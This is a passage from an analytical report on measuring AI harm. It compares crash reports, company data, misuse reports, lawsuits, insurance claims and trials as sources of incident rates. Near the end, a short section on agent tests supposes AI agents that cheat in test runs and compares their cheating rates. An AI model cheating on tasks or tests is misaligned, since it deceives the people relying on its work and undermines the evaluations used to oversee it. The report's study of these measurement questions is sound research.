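Some of OpenAI's other figures provide a partial check. For the October 2025 update, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the share of undesired replies fell from 20% to 8%. This 60% reduction is close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for actual use. In separate tests described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), unsafe replies about self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11%, a 44% reduction.

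The agreement is worse for the larger change from GPT-4o, the earlier default model. The assumed shares fall from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the two models' replies found only 52% fewer undesired ones. If replies had improved by 52% from August onwards, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen by about 30%. The trend has the same direction in both cases, but its size depends on which of OpenAI's tests an analyst chooses.

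Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, based on a simulation which assumed that the true harm figures probably lay between half and twice the estimates, and the exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulated cases and rises in about 14%. The method counts only the difference between those two shares as classifiable, so the published weight is more cautious and is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

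The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. In this study they are linked, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies. If they overestimated the number of users by 20%, harm and exposure would both be 20% too high and the rate would not change. The main doubt is whether the test results apply to real conversations, and the simulation allows for that only through its rough factor of two.

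### Questions the method could not answer

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three other harms, each time because they lacked a usable estimate of harm, exposure or both.

The measure for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial organisations was data breaches recorded by the telecoms company Verizon. Breaches at organisations known to be large fell from 117 to 50 between one year and the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases the organisation's size was unknown. Someone could therefore report a 57% fall or a 40% rise from the same data. Nobody had recorded which breaches involved AI or how many attacks had failed.

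The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year of wrongful arrest following facial recognition errors from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. Dividing the known arrests by the known searches would give a meaningless rate because the arrests and searches largely involve different police forces.

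One measure relevant to investment scams that use deepfakes is the number of investment fraud complaints to the FBI, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to about 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but that was the first year the FBI's report had a section on AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of consumer fraud victims complain to an authority or consumer body. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempted scams had grown faster than successful ones, but they had no count of attempts.

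Deliberate harms are especially hard to measure because attackers don't announce their attempts and targets rarely report the ones that fail. Declining to estimate a rate at least shows which data are missing. For example, if the law required police to publish how many facial recognition searches they run, researchers could divide the number of harms by that figure to get a rate.

### Crash reports and miles driven

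Driverless cars come closest to allowing direct measurement. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported incidents over an estimated 57 million miles for 2024, and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million miles for 2025. Reported incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

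The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it relies on milestones announced by Waymo, the largest American operator, and on two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Mengesha and colleagues used the average. Using only one of the estimates would give either about 233 million miles and a rate of 4.4, or about 136 million miles and a rate of 7.5. Both rates are below the 2024 rate.

A change in the reporting rules is harder to correct for. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. Since 16 June 2025, they can leave out some minor ones, such as a crash in which another vehicle hits the car, nobody is hurt and the damage is under $1,000. Usually only one company now has to report each crash. Some of the apparent improvement in 2025 could therefore come from the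 new rules. Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, but they assumed the incident counts were accurate to within about 10%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reduced this problem by counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it first excluded a quarter of the records because they described events off public roads, cars under manual control or incidents that were not crashes. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough to meet the police-reporting standard. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of these, Cruise vehicles in 50, Zoox vehicles in 10 and other companies' in 10.

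A ranking by number of crashes would put Waymo last for safety, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because it had mileage only for Waymo. Waymo's cars had 89 crashes, 64 of them during about 50 million miles of driving without a supervising human. Smart Cities Dive reports the rate for those miles as 1.28 crashes per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. With chance variation in 64 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes this as evidence of greater safety "on a limited scale", since it covers one company in four cities.

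The head of an association of state road safety officials said that opinion should be guided by such data, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. But regulators will not always have the data, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the city figures on its website add up to about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every operator report its monthly mileage by location.

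### Crash reports compared with the news

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with autonomous vehicle incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for a lag of up to six months in either direction raised this to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

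Abraham and colleagues also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The AIID was therefore almost useless for tracking month-to-month changes in collisions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID, because its series appears to include supervised Teslas and some crashes outside California. Most reported collisions are also minor, and a news-based database may still record most deaths. But readers would learn very little from the news about whether test vehicles were colliding more often.

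Abraham and colleagues then divided the AIID's counts by miles driven. The number of incidents was flat and the rate per mile declined, which they attribute to growing use of the cars. With so few incidents, however, a decline of that size could easily have occurred by chance, even if the mileage figures are accurate.

For deepfakes, they had no count of use, so they used the number of stars that eight popular deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Stars are similar to bookmarks, so they give some idea of how many programmers have noticed a tool, but not how many deepfakes people make with it.

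### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the crash-reporting rules. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the reporting duties that existed in May 2026. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models or "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Reports about the models go to the EU's AI Office, and reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities. Nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

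California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a few developers of the most advanced models. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Individual reports need not be public, but the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similarly narrow scope and takes effect in January 2027.

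SB 53 and the RAISE Act may help authorities investigate a severe failure, but they will not show how often AI harms people. A bank whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants has no duty under either law. Even a complete count of catastrophes would contain too few events to rank common harms such as fraud and discrimination.

### Reports that follow publicity

Press coverage can affect crash reports even when the law requires them, because companies can report only the crashes they learn about. Under NHTSA's rules, the reporting deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash. Sensors in driverless fleets usually alert the operator directly. But manufacturers of driver-assistance systems, which need constant supervision by a human driver, may not hear about a crash unless the owner contacts them, and more owners might do so after a widely reported crash.

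One such surge occurred in New Zealand after the maker of a thyroid drug changed the inactive ingredients in its tablets in 2007 but kept the same active ingredient. According to *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years and received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. Press and television coverage encouraged people to connect their symptoms with the new tablets. Some patients may have reacted badly to the change, but nobody could tell how many from the number of reports.

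Reports about AI could rise in the same way. After a news story about chatbots and delusions, a psychiatrist might start asking every patient about chatbot use and find cases that colleagues had missed. The psychiatrist's reports could all be accurate, but publicity would still have caused the increase. A regulator could check whether cases were rising by having a fixed sample of clinics ask every patient the same questions each year.

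The press can also report counts drawn from its own coverage as if they were independent evidence. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post which stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study".

### What companies report about misuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on people who use their models for crime, spying or propaganda. The companies can see activity that journalists cannot. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack in which a state-sponsored group used its model with little human involvement. Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's analysis of 793 users whom Anthropic caught breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical offender sought help with about 15 attack techniques.

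The number 793 includes only people whom Anthropic detected, so it does not show how common misuse is. A company that looked less carefully would find fewer people even if misuse were just as common. Such reports also leave out people who download a model and run it on their own computers. They are useful for learning which methods attackers try and what help they want, but less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed.

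Companies could provide better rates by reviewing a random sample of conversations, with privacy protections, and publishing how many they reviewed, how many broke the rules and how reviewers decided. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is a step towards this. However, OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects rare conversations can significantly change the result, and its clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Outside reviewers would need access to the same sample to check the company's figure.

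### Court and insurance claims

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that companies would otherwise keep private, such as chat logs and internal emails. They are a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because a case requires a victim who knows about the harm and can find a lawyer. In the comparison of federal court opinions with AIID incidents, copyright disputes made up a much larger share of the opinions than of the incidents. Publicity about one lawsuit can also prompt others.

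Insurance claims are better suited than lawsuits to measuring rates, because insurers know how many policies they have sold and can calculate losses per policy. They mostly cannot do this for AI yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, which neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer may therefore pay for an AI agent's failure without recording AI as the cause.

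Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from some policies, which creates another gap in claims data. If an insurer paid 100 such claims in one year and excluded them the next, its records would show a drop to zero even if its customers lost just as much. Claims are also a poor measure of harm to people who have no insurance, and of harms such as lost privacy that are hard to express in money.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which combined medical malpractice claims, turned the findings into better practice and helped reduce deaths. This is a strong argument for learning from claims, whether or not they are representative, because even a few detailed cases can reveal a dangerous procedure. As evidence that AI incidents are becoming more severe, they cite the change from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful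 death cases in 2025, which are also the kind of cases newspapers like to cover.

### Tests of harms that have not happened

None of these records can measure a harm that has never occurred, but controlled tests can measure one step that would lead to it. For example, one fear is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Researchers have no attacks of this kind to count, but they can test whether AI makes novices better at laboratory work.

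In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or ordinary internet access alone. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because assignment was random, differences in prior skill are unlikely to explain the result.

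The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not test experienced biologists, who might benefit more.

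Tests of AI agents can involve many more trials because a computer can repeat a task thousands of times. When every model faces the same scenarios, as in Wang and colleagues' replications of reported incidents, neither a model's popularity nor press interest in it can explain differences in failure rates.

A large difference in cheating rates matters to anyone choosing an agent for similar work, but it does not show which model causes the most harm in practice. In a hypothetical example, one agent cheats in 50% of test runs and another in 1%. If people give the first agent a million similar tasks and the second 100 million, the first cheats 500,000 times and the second a million times. The test also does not measure how much damage the cheating does.

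A model that never fails in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or up to 30,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. More runs without a failure would lower this limit, but they would not reveal a failure that occurs only in situations the testers never thought of.

### Choosing a source

In the table, independence means how far a source's figures would stay the same if press interest changed but the harm did not. The independence ratings are judgements based on how each source collects its cases.

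| Source | Denominator | Main blind spots | Independence from the press | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | Miles driven, where companies publish them | Crashes the company never learns about, changes in the rules | High for driverless fleets, lower for driver assistance | Comparing crash rates |
| Serious-incident reports under AI laws | None in public | Smaller harms, companies outside the law | Moderate, since publicity can alert companies to incidents | Investigating severe failures |
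| Company data on use | Users or conversations | Other companies' products, outside checks | High, though publicity can influence what companies publish | Following private harms over time |
| Company misuse reports | Usually none | Undetected misuse, models that people run themselves | Fairly high | Discovering attackers' methods |
| Fraud complaints | Population, but not attempted frauds | Most victims, AI's role in the fraud | Moderate, since news helps victims recognise fraud | A minimum for cases and losses |
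| Court claims | None | Victims without evidence or a lawyer | Low | Detailed evidence about causes |
| Insurance claims | Policies sold | Excluded or uninsured losses, claims not labelled as AI | Fairly high | Measuring financial severity |
| Randomised trials | Participants in each group | Small effects, newer models, other kinds of user | High | Testing whether AI makes a difference |
| Agent tests | Test runs | Untested situations, frequency in real use | High, unless testers take their scenarios from the news | Comparing models under equal conditions |
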